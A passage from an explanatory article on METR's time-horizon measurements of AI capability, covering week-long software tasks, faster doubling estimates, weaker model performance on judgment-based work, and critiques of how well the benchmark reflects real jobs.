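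Human time can also fail as a scale of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time poorly predicted models' success on questions about videos, and another study that found the same problem across a broad range of paid work. Kordi and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between human and model difficulty on benchmark questions. Human time may work unusually well for software tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it isn't guaranteed to keep working on tasks longer than those METR had. The curve could flatten again or suddenly steepen for tasks that take people a week.

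### Week-long tasks and judgment

METR published results on longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The report has separate appendices on estimating difficulty and timing people, and on diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others that are more open-ended.

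*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that the horizon of the leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months. This pace is nearly twice the original estimate of one doubling every seven months. It also says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures fit the earlier measurements quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Growth from one hour to 40 hours is 5.3 doublings, which would take 19 months at the new rate, until about September 2026.

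The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, still reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

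METR had warned about this difference before. Its tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR had found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole. Developers also train models by rewarding them on problems with checkable answers, so models have probably improved most on the tasks that are easiest to score automatically.

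OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the real horizons are far shorter than the famous ones. He calculates that at 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam took the expected horizons from extrapolations based on another index, not from METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

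METR still predicts some gap, since it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The same model can have a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks and a much shorter one on an employee's everyday requests. On work such as designing evaluations or judging arguments, METR has only a rough verdict of above or below the bar, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends to remain hard to establish.
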